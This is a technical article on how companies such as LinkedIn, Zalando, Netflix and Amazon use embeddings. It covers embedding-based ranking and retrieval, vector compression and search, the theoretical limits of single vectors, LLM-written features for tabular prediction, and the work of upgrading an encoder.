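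The ranker's performance also depended on where the averaged vector was added. Placing it before the customer's recent activity, as if it were the first event, improved the offline ranking score by 1.31 percent. Adding it to every event improved the score by 0.45 percent, while adding it only at the output lowered the score by 0.70 percent. In the live test, the first method raised engagement by 1.16 percent for customers who were browsing, but had no significant effect on search, where customers have already stated what they want in the query. Revenue per user rose by 0.42 percent overall.

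Stored vectors also become outdated. At Pinterest, the gain of 0.09 percent from fine-tuned embeddings shrank to 0.04 percent when the data behind them was three months old, and disappeared at six months. Refreshing the vectors can create a mismatch with the model that uses them. Zalando's live store holds only one version of the vectors, so if engineers respond to a fault by restoring last week's ranker, it will receive vectors newer than those it trained on.

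This is particularly serious for encoders that learn from behavior. Zielnicki and Hsiao (2025), in *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization*, explain why with an example from recommendation models that score an item by the dot product of a user vector u and an item vector v. Rotating all the vectors by the same matrix R leaves every score unchanged:

(uR) · (vR) = u · v

Rotating all of a model's embeddings together doesn't change its scores, so each retraining can produce a different orientation. In models that Netflix trained two weeks apart, the two vectors for the same user had an average cosine similarity of only 0.013. A downstream model trained on three months of daily samples might need 900 million vectors recomputed after each retraining. Zielnicki and Hsiao avoid this by transforming each new set of vectors to line up with an earlier one, which raised the similarity to 0.82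 without changing any scores.

Dzhoha and Malykh object that this method requires a stored transformation for every version and has trouble when the catalog changes. Zalando's averages don't need a transformation, because the CLIP vectors stay the same and only the customer's list of products changes. If each CLIP vector has length 1 and the number of products stays constant, the average can move by at most τ, the number of products that entered or left the list divided by its length. Over 10 days, τ was 5.4 percent on average, and the old and new averages had a cosine similarity of 0.985. The averages remain this stable only while Zalando keeps the same CLIP model.

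## Finding candidates by embedding similarity

A retriever that matches meaning has to search the whole catalog in a fraction of a second, so it depends mostly on the embeddings themselves, whereas a ranker can combine an embedding with hundreds of other features. The usual design has two encoders. One turns every item into a vector in advance, for storage in an index. The other turns each query into a vector when it arrives, and the retriever returns the items whose vectors are closest. The same model can serve as both encoders, as in LinkedIn's people search.

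LinkedIn's ranker processes a query and an item together, so it can compare their details, but it has to run once for every pair. With two encoders, the large model runs once per item and once per query. Each pair then needs only a cosine similarity, which is the dot product for vectors of length 1. A GPU can compute millions of these at once. The drawback, as with Meta's user embeddings, is that the encoder has to summarize each item in advance.

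A ranker can only rank the items that the retriever finds. If the retriever finds 80 percent of the relevant jobs, even a perfect ranker can show at most 80 percent of them. Engineers therefore care most about a retriever's recall, the share of relevant items it finds.

### Training with hard negatives

A general text encoder places texts on similar subjects close together, but a good answer to a query is often a different kind of text from the query. Teams therefore fine-tune the encoder on matching pairs, usually with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE:

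L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the query's similarity to a relevant item, and each s⁻ is its similarity to an irrelevant one, known as a negative. The constant τ, called the temperature, is often between 0.02 and 0.05. The loss is close to zero when s⁺ exceeds every s⁻ by much more than τ.

Most negatives take no extra work to collect, because the items that match the other queries in a training batch serve as negatives for each query. But these are usually easy. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Das, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a LinkedIn search for "a fintech founder in Berlin who worked in payments". A nurse in Toronto would be an easy negative, while a fintech founder with the same background who lives in Munich would be a hard one.

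Suppose the right profile has a similarity of 0.80, the nurse 0.20 and the Munich founder 0.75, with τ = 0.05. If the nurse is the only negative, the loss is about 0.000006, and the encoder learns almost nothing from the example. Using the Munich founder as the negative instead raises the loss to 0.31, and training widens the gap between the two founders' similarities.

Hard negatives need reliable labels because an unlabeled profile close to a query may well be a good answer. Training on it as a negative would then teach the encoder a mistake. This is one reason to have a large model grade the examples.

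### Searching a billion vectors

The simplest index compares the query with every stored vector. This exhaustive search always finds the nearest ones, but its cost grows in proportion to the catalog. Memory is often the first obstacle. A billion vectors of 1,024 numbers, at four bytes per number, take up

1,000,000,000 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.1 TB

LinkedIn's people search runs on Nvidia H200 GPUs, which have 141 GB of memory each, so these vectors alone would fill 30 of them. If each vector had 256 numbers of one byte each, the same billion items would take up 256 GB and fit on two GPUs.

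Shortening vectors and rounding their numbers both save memory but lose information. Some encoders learn to put the most important information in the first part of the vector, so engineers can cut off the rest with less harm. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) combines shorter vectors with rounding to as little as two bits per number. According to the paper, a format that rounds many small numbers to zero can destroy a vector's direction, which cosine similarity depends on.

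Product quantization compresses vectors further. Software might cut each vector of 1,024 numbers into 64 pieces of 16 numbers and find 256 typical patterns for each piece. For each piece, it stores only the number of the closest pattern, which takes one byte. Each item therefore needs 64 bytes, and a billion items need 64 GB. When a query arrives, the software compares each of its pieces with that piece's 256 patterns once, then scores each item by adding up 64 of the stored results. Items with the same 64 bytes get the same score, so this method has trouble separating close candidates.

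Graph search saves computation by comparing the query with only some of the items in the catalog. The best-known version, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each item's vector to some of its neighbors and arranges the links in layers. The top layer has few items and long links, while the bottom layer has every item. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to the linked item closest to the query, and drops down a layer when no link brings it closer. It may need only a few thousand comparisons in a catalog of a billion items. But the links take up extra memory, and the search can miss a close item if no path leads to it in which every step moves closer to the query.

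Filters can leave approximate search with too few candidates. If someone wants jobs in Oslo and the software finds the 1,000 jobs with the most similar embeddings before applying the filter, only a handful may be in Oslo. An exhaustive search can remove jobs outside Oslo first and then pick the 1,000 most similar jobs that remain.

### LinkedIn's retriever

LinkedIn chose exhaustive search. According to Borisyuk and colleagues, its GPUs score up to 1.3 billion documents for a query and keep the best 1,000. The small language model described earlier then reorders the top 250.

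The encoder learned from search results that LinkedIn's 8B judge had graded. For each query, the engineers took one or two relevant results and two or three hard negatives. The hard negatives were results that the live system had ranked near the top but the judge considered irrelevant, so training concentrated on the system's own mistakes. A second loss, added to InfoNCE, pushes the relevant item ahead of each hard negative by at least a margin m:

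L_pair = Σ max(0, m − s⁺ + s⁻)

The table shows how each change affected job search, with scores for the top 50 results. Precision is the share of results that are relevant.

| Encoder | Precision | Recall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B baseline | 0.414 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| With a chat template | 0.446 | 0.830 | 0.788 |
| Then fine-tuned with InfoNCE | 0.471 | 0.874 | 0.829 |
| Then with hard negatives | 0.497 | 0.887 | 0.833 |
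| The same, training all weights | 0.505 | 0.899 | 0.842 |
| A 4B model, trained like the row above | 0.501 | 0.889 | 0.834 |

The chat template, which formats the input like a message to a chatbot, accounted for nearly half of the total gain in recall. Hard negatives improved precision much more than they improved NDCG. The 4B model, with half the parameters of the 8B model, came within one percentage point of it on every measure.

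A smaller encoder matters because encoding can take more compute than searching. LinkedIn's feed has a separate retriever, built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained on members' engagement with posts. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) reports that this system used 48 GPUs to compute embeddings and 24 to index and search them.

In people search, Borisyuk and colleagues measured the top 10 results of a 4B encoder.

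| Encoder | Precision | Recall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B baseline | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| With a chat template | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Then with hard negatives | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Then with more examples of weak query types | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Then with behavioral features | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For the fourth row, the engineers sorted queries into categories and multiplied each category's share of the training data by the ratio of the old retriever's precision to the new one's. If the old retriever had a precision of 0.50 on searches by company and the new one had 0.40, those searches would get 25 percent more weight.

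The last row adds facts about the searcher and the profile to the similarity score:

S(q, d) = w_0 × similarity(q, d) + w_1 f_1(q, d) + … + w_n f_n(q, d)

The features f include the profile's popularity and its distance from the searcher in LinkedIn's network. The weights w are learned from both the judge's grades and members' behavior. With w_0 = 1 and a bonus of 0.05 for a friend of a friend, a friend of a friend's profile with a similarity of 0.72 would rank above a stranger's profile at 0.75. The features slightly raised the AUC for predicting clicks, from 0.595 to 0.603. They also let LinkedIn run a single search instead of one for each network distance.

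The relevance scores in both tables have the same weakness as those for LinkedIn's ranker, because the judge that graded the results had also labeled the training data.

### Profiles that fail one requirement

Cosine similarity can hide a serious mismatch. The similarity of two vectors is a weighted sum of the similarities of their corresponding segments, so a strong match in one segment can make up for a failure in another. LinkedIn's relevance rules don't allow this. For example, someone who searches for a founder in Berlin doesn't want one in Munich, even if everything else matches.

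Das and colleagues therefore trained a newer encoder for people search. Its vectors have eight segments, including one each for location, company and job title. The final score depends on the worst match among the categories the searcher requires. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

| Profile | Job title | Location | Industry | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder in Munich | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
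| Startup director in Berlin | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Each profile has three such vectors, and comparing all of them with every query would take too much computation. A first scan therefore uses one vector per profile, stored at one byte per number, and compares it with the query using an ordinary dot product. It passes 8,000 candidates to a second step, which applies the stricter rule to all three vectors at two bytes per number and returns 1,000 profiles.

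The first scan needs to return many candidates. Its 8,000 candidates included 99.8 percent of the profiles that the stricter rule would choose from the full catalog, while 1,000 would have included only 44 percent. Rechecking the candidates also corrects rounding errors. A search using only one-byte numbers found 89 to 93 percent of the results of an exact two-byte search, and a second pass raised this to 99.6 to 99.8 percent.

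In a live test from April to June 2026, LinkedIn changed only the retriever. For broad searches, the share of relevant profiles in the top ten rose from 63.7 to 79.0 percent, according to LinkedIn's judge. Human reviewers who didn't know which system had produced the results also preferred the new one, but their figure rose by only 6 points on a sample of 50 queries. The different samples may explain part of the gap, and another likely reason is that the encoder had learned from the judge's grades. Das and colleagues report neither an increase nor a decline in members' engagement.

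### The limit of a single vector

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that vectors of a fixed length can't produce every combination of top results, however well the model is trained. In the simplest case, each vector is a single number. If four items have the vectors 1, 2, 3 and 4, a positive query ranks 4 and 3 highest and a negative query ranks 1 and 2 highest, so no query returns 1 and 4 as the top two.

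The proof counts how many different queries fit into the space. Suppose that a catalog has n items and that, for every set of k items, some query must score all k above the rest by a gap of at least 2γ. For vectors of length 1, the queries for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, which gives

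C(n, k) ≤ ((1 + γ) / γ)^d

and therefore

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Returning any 10 items out of a billion with a gap of 0.2 requires vectors of at least 81 numbers, far fewer than most encoders produce.

Larger sets need longer vectors and also limit how large the gap can be. Wang, Yin and colleagues show in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that when n is much larger than k, the gap can't exceed about 1/√k, however long the vectors are. For sets of 1,000, that is 0.032. (Weller and colleagues assume a gap of 0.2 even for sets this large, which no vectors could achieve.) With a gap of 0.032 and a billion items, the formula requires vectors of about 3,560 numbers. LinkedIn's earlier people-search vectors had 512, so they couldn't return some sets of 1,000 profiles with that gap. Most such sets are arbitrary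 groups of people nobody would search for together.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things a person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries is a question such as "Who likes apples?" Two documents answer each query. All the answers come from a group of 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair within that group. A smaller version has only those 46 documents.

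| System | Numbers per vector | Recall in top 2 of 46 documents | Recall in top 100 of 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Many short vectors | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 (keyword search) | One per word | 97.8% | 93.6% |

The single-vector models in the first three rows did very badly on these simple questions. Fine-tuning another encoder on similar examples raised its top-10 recall on the full test to only 2.8 percent, so unfamiliar material doesn't explain the poor results.

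### Short vectors or poor encoders

The theorem doesn't explain these failures either. For pairs from 46 documents and a gap of 0.2, the formula requires vectors of only 3 numbers. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, without any encoder, 12 numbers were enough. Models whose vectors have thousands of numbers have far more than they need to represent the answers. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) also objects that the theory doesn't show that LIMIT itself needs long vectors.

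Other mathematical results suggest that length is rarely the main problem. Wang and colleagues prove that if the gap can be arbitrarily small, the necessary length depends only on k, not on the size of the catalog. That result has limited practical use, because rounding would erase a tiny gap. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) instead require nearly the largest possible gap and prove that a length proportional to k log n is enough. Growing a catalog from a million items to a billion would then require vectors only about 1.5 times as long, which helps explain why vectors of roughly 1,000 numbers can work for very large catalogs.

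In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed on 20 datasets and used the known answers to calculate the best query vector they could find for each query. These vectors achieved a recall of at least 95 percent on nearly all the datasets, even when DistilBERT, a small and old encoder, produced the document vectors. Real query encoders rarely exceeded 50 percent recall. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered every training query correctly but had a recall of only 6.8 percent on new queries.

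The stored vectors could therefore support much better retrieval, but the encoder has to learn where to place a query whose answers it doesn't know. Wikum and colleagues also prove that this can be very hard, by constructing a task that a small network can perform perfectly but that a broad class of training methods cannot learn in any reasonable time. They acknowledge that the task is artificial and that their experiments partly reflect their own training setup. Some of their datasets had fewer than 100 training queries, whereas Das and colleagues trained on about a million graded examples. The gap between what the vectors could support and what a trained encoder achieves is probably smaller for companies with that much data.

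### Multi-vector and keyword search

One remedy is to store several vectors for each item, often one per token, as ColBERT models like Lazada's do. The score is the average similarity between each query vector and its closest document vector:

score(Q, D) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q max_d (q · d)

Q and D are the sets of query and document vectors, and |Q| is the number of query vectors. Because D can contain several vectors, a document about someone who likes apples and sailing can match either interest without one vector having to represent both. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) proves that single vectors of the same total size cannot closely approximate some of these scores.

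In experiments by Wikum and colleagues, a multi-vector model had a recall of 99.8 percent on new LIMIT queries after fine-tuning. But on BRIGHT, a collection of difficult questions in 12 categories, its average recall was about 18 percent, compared with 25 percent for the single-vector Qwen3 model. Extra vectors therefore don't guarantee better results, though the comparison doesn't isolate their effect because the multi-vector model was much smaller.

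Storing many vectors per document also makes the index larger. A billion documents with 100 vectors each, at 128 one-byte numbers per vector, would take up 12.8 TB. *LEMUR* (2026) reduces the resources needed by learning to turn each set of vectors into a single vector for the search. Das and colleagues compromised by storing just three vectors per profile and using two of them only in the second step.

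Keyword search avoids the problem in another way, because BM25 in effect has a separate dimension for every word in the vocabulary. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query, and rare words count for more. This suits LIMIT, where the query and the answer both contain the word "apples". When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the smaller test with synonyms, BM25's recall fell by more than 89 percent, while Qwen3's fell by 39 percent. The two methods fail on different queries, which supports Target's approach of running both and merging their results.

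A more powerful ranker can't replace a better retriever, because it can only rank the documents the retriever finds. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 LIMIT queries correctly, but Weller and colleagues had given it all 46 documents at once, so every answer was already among the candidates.

It is also hard to find out which items a retriever misses. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, though small classifiers can predict which ones. A company's records may not reveal these gaps. LinkedIn draws its training examples from results shown in past searches, so a profile that the old retriever never found can't become a positive example. Das and colleagues' main recall measure has a similar gap. It counts only the relevant profiles within a model's own top 100, so a model isn't penalized for leaving out a perfect match.

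## Features for tables written by language models

Banks, insurers and hospitals make many predictions from tables, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each known fact. Boosted trees like Target's work well on tables, but they can use only the columns they are given. A language model can add new ones, such as "debt divided by income". Unlike the numbers in an embedding, a column like this has a meaning that a person can check.

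There are three ways to do this, and they differ in how often the language model has to run. The examples are invented.

| What the model does | Example | When it has to run again |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts a fact from free text | "Rear-ended at a red light" becomes "other driver at fault: yes" | For every new text |
| Writes a formula over existing columns | Debt divided by income | Only to look for better formulas |
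| Supplies background knowledge about a category | "Roofer" becomes "works outdoors: yes" | For every new category |

### The propose-and-test loop

Most research concerns formulas. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced an early method called CAAFE (context-aware automated feature engineering). It works in a loop:

1. A user describes the table and the prediction task. Software adds the column names, the data types, the share of missing values and ten sample rows.
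2. GPT-4 writes a few lines of code that compute a new column, with a comment on why the column should help.
3. Software runs the code on the training and validation data. If the code fails, the error message goes into the next prompt.
4. A classifier trains with the new column, and the software compares its validation scores with those of a classifier trained without it.
5. The column stays if the average of the changes in accuracy and AUC is above zero. Otherwise the software discards it.

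The loop runs ten times, and each round builds on the columns kept so far.

Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan.

| Applicant | Debt | Income | Debt / income | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.50 | No |
| B | $12,000 | $60,000 | 0.20 | Yes |
| C | $30,000 | $100,000 | 0.30 | Yes |
| D | $40,000 | $80,000 | 0.50 | No |

Each split in a decision tree uses one column. A cutoff of 0.4 on the debt-to-income ratio separates the applicants who repaid from those who didn't, while no single cutoff on debt or income alone does. Trees could approximate the ratio with many splits on debt and income, but learning those splits would take more data.

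If the new column raised AUC by 0.020 and lowered accuracy by 0.004, CAAFE would keep it because the average change, +0.008, is positive. If the model next proposed debt plus income and both scores fell, CAAFE would discard that column. The lender is left with a line of code that divides one number by another and runs on every new application without the language model.

### Newer methods and their gains

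CAAFE improves one set of columns step by step, so it can stop improving before it finds the best set. *LLM-FE* (Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy, 2025) instead keeps several separate populations of programs. Each prompt includes some of the best programs so far, and the language model writes variations on them.

Two methods from November 2026 change what the search works on. *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (Thompson, Ştefănescu and colleagues, 2026) scores each new column separately and recombines the most useful ones without calling the language model. *TabDAG* (Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) has the language model edit a graph of columns in which one new column can build on another.

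| Method | Language model | Tables | Result with the new columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAFE | GPT-4 | 14 | Average AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.822 |
| LLM-FE | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19 | Average accuracy rose from about 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Thompson's method | gpt-5.6-luna | 16 | Median accuracy gain of 2.2% |
| TabDAG | Gemini 3 Flash | 10, each with three predictors | Higher scores in 26 of 30 cases |

A few unusual tables account for most of the first two gains. About three-quarters of CAAFE's average gain comes from a table of final tic-tac-toe positions, where GPT-4 could write code that checks for three in a row. Without that table, the average AUC gain is about 0.006. About two-thirds of LLM-FE's average gain comes from two tables, one on which way a balance scale tips and one on positions in the board game Jungle Chess. On LLM-FE's other 17 tables, accuracy rose by an average of about 0.65 percentage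 points. In all three unusual tables, a known rule produced the answers. Loan repayments follow no such rule, so a lender should probably expect the smaller gains.

TabDAG's typical gain was also small, equivalent to about 0.2 points of accuracy on a yes-or-no task, though a few cases gained far more.

It is harder to tell which method is best. On the 16 tables in Thompson's comparison, LLM-FE had a median gain of only 0.82 percent, but it used a much older language model. When Volkova and colleagues gave LLM-FE and TabDAG the same model and the same number of tries, TabDAG ranked higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) compares six methods that use language models, and on four of its measures, all six score within 1.5 points of one another.

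Much of the benefit is available without a long search. Volkova and colleagues also prompted the model without feedback, and the best of 16 proposals typically achieved 79 percent of the full search's validation gain. But on half of the tables, predictions were worse with a single untested proposal than with the original columns. Testing the columns therefore seems to matter more than refining them over many rounds.

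### When validation gains disappear

When the loop tests hundreds of columns, some will help on the validation rows by luck. In one of Thompson's tables, which had only 221 validation rows, the chosen columns raised accuracy on those rows by 14.9 percent but lowered it by 7.1 percent on new rows. For tables with more than 40,000 rows in total, the gains on validation rows and new rows differed by at most 0.2 points.

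*LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the main designs from 15 published methods under the same conditions, mostly with GPT-4o. The design with the largest validation gain in classification, 3.55 points, gained only 0.73 points on test data. Its loop had selected columns to suit one kind of predictor, a random forest. With AutoGluon, which trains and combines many kinds of predictor, the same columns lowered accuracy by 0.32 points.

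With AutoGluon as the predictor, 14 of the 22 language-model designs lowered average accuracy, and the best raised it by 0.13 points. Autofeat, an older method that uses no language model, raised it by 0.31 points. These tables were deliberately hard, and a team with a simpler predictor might gain more. However, *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a comparison on 13 tables in which methods using GPT-4o generally did better than older automatic ones.

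### A preference for simple operations

In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) had four language models build columns from a fixed list of operations. They compared these columns with the output of OpenFE, a program that generates all possible columns from such a list and keeps the most useful. Across 27 tables, OpenFE most often kept columns that rank a value within a group, such as an applicant's income among people with the same occupation.

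Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and one other operation made up 94 percent of the operations GPT-4o-mini used, with multiplication alone making up 32 percent. For OpenFE, it took ten operations to reach 90 percent. The two smaller models in the test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, most often used the average within a group, which counts as a complex operation.

Columns from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash lowered predictive performance on average, even though the software had kept only columns that helped on validation data. The smaller models' columns helped somewhat, and OpenFE's helped most, improving results on 21 of the 27 tables. But OpenFE's choices are only a stand-in for the best possible ones, and the fixed list prevented the language models from writing more inventive code.

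Later methods produce more complex columns, but much of the change comes from the instructions in their prompts. Abhyankar and colleagues tell the model to avoid basic arithmetic in some prompts, and about 45 percent of LLM-FE's columns count as complex by the 2024 definition. With Gemini 3 Flash, 36 percent of TabDAG's columns build on other new columns.

The same model still wrote simpler columns when it had more freedom. When it wrote ordinary Python, 30 percent of its columns only rescaled or relabeled a single existing column, compared with 11 percent when it used TabDAG's format. Newer models can therefore write complex features, but they don't reliably do so by default. These experiments don't repeat the 2024 count of operations, so they can't show how much the preference for simple features has weakened.

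### Background knowledge

A formula can also add knowledge that the table lacks, which can be both useful and dangerous. Hollmann and colleagues illustrated this with an invented table of people's first names and whether they were doctors or nurses. GPT-4 generated a column for names ending in "a", with the explanation that such names are more common among women and that the professions might have a gender bias. The column uses real knowledge about names, but it would also bring a stereotype into the predictor. CAAFE's test would keep the column if the training data had the same bias.

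Column names matter because the model uses them to interpret the data. LLM-FE did much worse when the prompt replaced them with placeholders and omitted the task description. TabDAG still improved on the original columns when the column names were hidden or shuffled, though correct names led to better results sooner. Some of the gain therefore comes from trial and error with arithmetic, which needs no knowledge of the subject.

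### LinkedIn's member summaries

Extracting facts from text is harder to check because the usefulness of a fact depends on what is being predicted. At LinkedIn, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters summarizes a member's profile, professional content, search activity and past queries. Ordinary summaries made predictions worse, so Borisyuk and colleagues trained the model on how useful its summaries were.

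They took a member's history of documents and actions and held back the last action. A second model, which predicts members' actions, then had to guess it from the summary s. A wrong guess earned no reward. A correct one earned

R(s) = 1 − λ_len ℓ(s) + λ_qual q(s)

where ℓ is a penalty for length, q is a larger model's score for accuracy and relevance, and the two λ values set how much each counts. A summary that left out a member's recent move into nursing might read well, but it would earn nothing if the second model then failed to predict a click on a nursing job.

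The summaries raised the second model's AUC for predicting clicks in job search from 0.6730 to 0.6772. Borisyuk and colleagues report this as a 0.7 percent gain, dividing the increase by their simplest version's score of 0.6069. The gain may be small because the model already had members' profile text and recent activity, which had added far more. The second model is a language model, so it can take the summaries as text. An insurer using boosted trees would have to turn each document into separate columns, and the gain might be different.

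### Leakage, familiar tables and unstable values

A column leaks the answer if it contains information that won't be available when the predictor is in use. Suppose a lender's table has one taxidermist, who defaulted, and a language model proposes a column with the default rate for each occupation. The taxidermist's value is 100 percent, which is the answer in another form. If the software also uses the validation rows to compute the rates, validation scores will rise and the loop will keep the column. The advantage will disappear on new applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

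TabDAG checks whether a column depends on the answer in the same row. It changes the answer in individual rows and rejects the column if its value in the same row changes too. Among the failures that Volkova and colleagues could inspect, 16 candidates in TabDAG's format had failed this check, compared with 59 and 89 in two less restricted formats.

The check can't detect facts that were recorded too late to use in a prediction. A count of calls from debt collectors would predict defaults very well, but the calls start only after a borrower stops paying. Free text carries the same risk, since a hospital note may mention the diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict. Such columns would raise validation scores, so a person has to check when each fact became available.

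Another problem is that a language model may have seen public test tables in training. Küken and colleagues tested for this by asking models to complete parts of 35 tables from memory. For 8 of the tables, at least one model succeeded at least half the time in one of the tests. A model that doesn't remember the rows may still have learned from public discussions of the data which columns work well. Abhyankar and colleagues also tried LLM-FE on five tables that GPT-3.5 Turbo was unlikely to have seen. These tables are more like a company's private data than the well-known ones are, and accuracy on them rose by 0 to 0.5 points.

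Results can also change from one run to the next. When Volkova and colleagues repeated some of their searches, the test scores typically differed by 0.0024, about as much as TabDAG's typical gain. The overall improvement across the 30 cases remained when they simulated this much variation, but a team working on one table couldn't be confident that a gain of that size was real.

A formula in code gives the same value for the same row every time, but a language model that extracts facts may give different values. If it rates an injury as 3 out of 5 in one run and 4 in the next, and a tree splits at 3.5, the same claim will get two different predictions. Storing the first value keeps the prediction stable for that claim, but two similar claims could still get different ratings. Running the extraction twice on a sample of texts would show which columns vary too much to use.

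## Replacing the encoder that everything depends on

A company that switches to a better encoder has to replace all its stored vectors and update everything it built on them, because a vector is meaningful only when compared with other vectors from the same encoder. A feature written as a formula avoids this problem because it keeps working without the language model that wrote it.

### Why vectors from two encoders don't mix

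Two encoders, like Netflix's retrained models, can learn the same arrangement of items in different orientations because training gives no axis a fixed meaning. In this invented example, an outdoor shop's new encoder produces the old encoder's vectors rotated by 90 degrees.

| Product | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Hiking boots | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
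| Tents | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Every vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product. With either encoder, running shoes and boots have a similarity of 0.8, boots and tents 0.6, and running shoes and tents 0, so search would work equally well with either one. But if the new encoder encodes a search for running shoes while the index still holds the old vectors, tents score 1, boots 0.6 and running shoes 0.

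A linear head fails in a similar way. With weights of (1, 0) and a cutoff of 0.5, it correctly classifies shoes and boots as footwear from the old vectors. On the new vectors, its scores are 0, −0.6 and −1, so it classifies nothing as footwear. Neither mistake causes an error message, because the new vectors have the expected length.

Real encoders differ by more than a rotation, because a better encoder also changes which items are close together. In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Amazon trained an old and a new face recognition encoder separately. With false alarms limited to 1 percent, the old encoder identified the right person in 59.3 percent of searches. When they encoded the queries with the new encoder but kept the old vectors, the rate fell to 0.0 percent.

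Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *RELAY*, ran similar tests at Alibaba on finding an image from its caption. When the old and new encoders came from different base models, searching the old vectors with new queries ranked the right image first at most 0.06 percent of the time. But queries from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a model with 2 billion parameters, worked on the original model's vectors and raised the success rate from 61.1 to 67.5 percent. Light fine-tuning may therefore leave the existing vectors usable, and a team can test this before planning a backfill.

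### An upgrade in six steps

1. **Embed everything again.** Engineers run the new encoder on the original texts or images, so the company must have kept them. Items that arrive in the meantime need both vectors.
2. **Build a second index.** It holds the new vectors and runs beside the one in use.
3. **Retrain each head.** The old labels are still valid, but the training examples need new vectors. The team also has to reset any similarity cutoffs, because 0.8 from one encoder may not mean the same as 0.8 from another.
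4. **Run both versions.** The new one can first process copies of live queries without showing the results, then serve a small share of users.
5. **Switch.** The query encoder, index and heads have to change together.
6. **Keep a way back.** The old index has to stay available and keep receiving new items until the team trusts the new one.

The encoding is the easiest part to price. A billion documents of 500 tokens each contain 500 billion tokens. Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* lists gemini-embedding-001 at $0.15 per million tokens, so the bill would be

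500,000 million tokens × $0.15 = $75,000

According to Google's documentation page *Embeddings*, batch jobs return their results later but cost half as much, which would reduce the bill to $37,500. At the OpenAI prices in gentic.news' *openai clarifies text embedding 3*, the same job would cost $10,000 with text-embedding-3-small and $65,000 with text-embedding-3-large.

A company can also run an encoder on its own machines. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) roughly estimates that encoding a billion items would take three to six weeks on one A100 GPU, and that building the index would take another two to three weeks of CPU time. Larger encoders would take longer.

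Running both versions at once also requires storing two sets of vectors, which adds to the cost. Google's encoders produce 3,072 numbers per vector by default, so a billion new vectors at four bytes per number would take up 12.3 TB in addition to the old ones. With 768 numbers per vector, they would take up 3.1 TB. For a company of this size, retraining and testing all the downstream models probably costs more than the encoding.

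### Training the new encoder to match the old one

One way to avoid or postpone the backfill is to make the new encoder use the old axes. Shen and colleagues call this backward-compatible training. Their encoders learn by classification, with a head that names the person in each training image. The new encoder φ has a new head w, but it also has to work with the old head:

L_BCT = L(w, φ; new data) + λ L(w_old, φ; compatibility data)

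The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, the old head's weights w_old stay fixed, and λ sets how much compatibility counts. The old head identifies a person correctly only if the vector lies roughly where the old encoder would have put it. In the shop example, the rotated encoder would have a high loss under the footwear head, and training would push it back toward the old orientation.

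The compatibility data can be the old training set or the new one. The old head has no weights for people who appear only in the new data, so Shen and colleagues used the average of the old encoder's vectors for each of those people. With these weights, new queries identified the right person among the old vectors in 70.7 percent of searches, up from 59.3 percent. Training a new encoder without the constraint and encoding every image again brought the figure to 76.9 percent. Compatible training achieved about 65 percent of that gain without a backfill.

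A simpler method, which pulled each new vector toward the old vector for the same image, reached only 0.5 percent. Shen and colleagues suggest that it restricted the new encoder too much.

Compatibility also reduced performance even after a full backfill, when the compatible encoder reached 74.4 percent, 2.5 points less than the unconstrained one. In another test, where the old and new encoders used very different classification losses, the method failed, and new queries did worse than the old system. However, a third encoder trained to match the second also worked with the first one's vectors.

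Only whoever trains the encoder can use this method. *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2022) notes that the early methods depend heavily on the old training data or classes, which a customer of an embedding service doesn't have.

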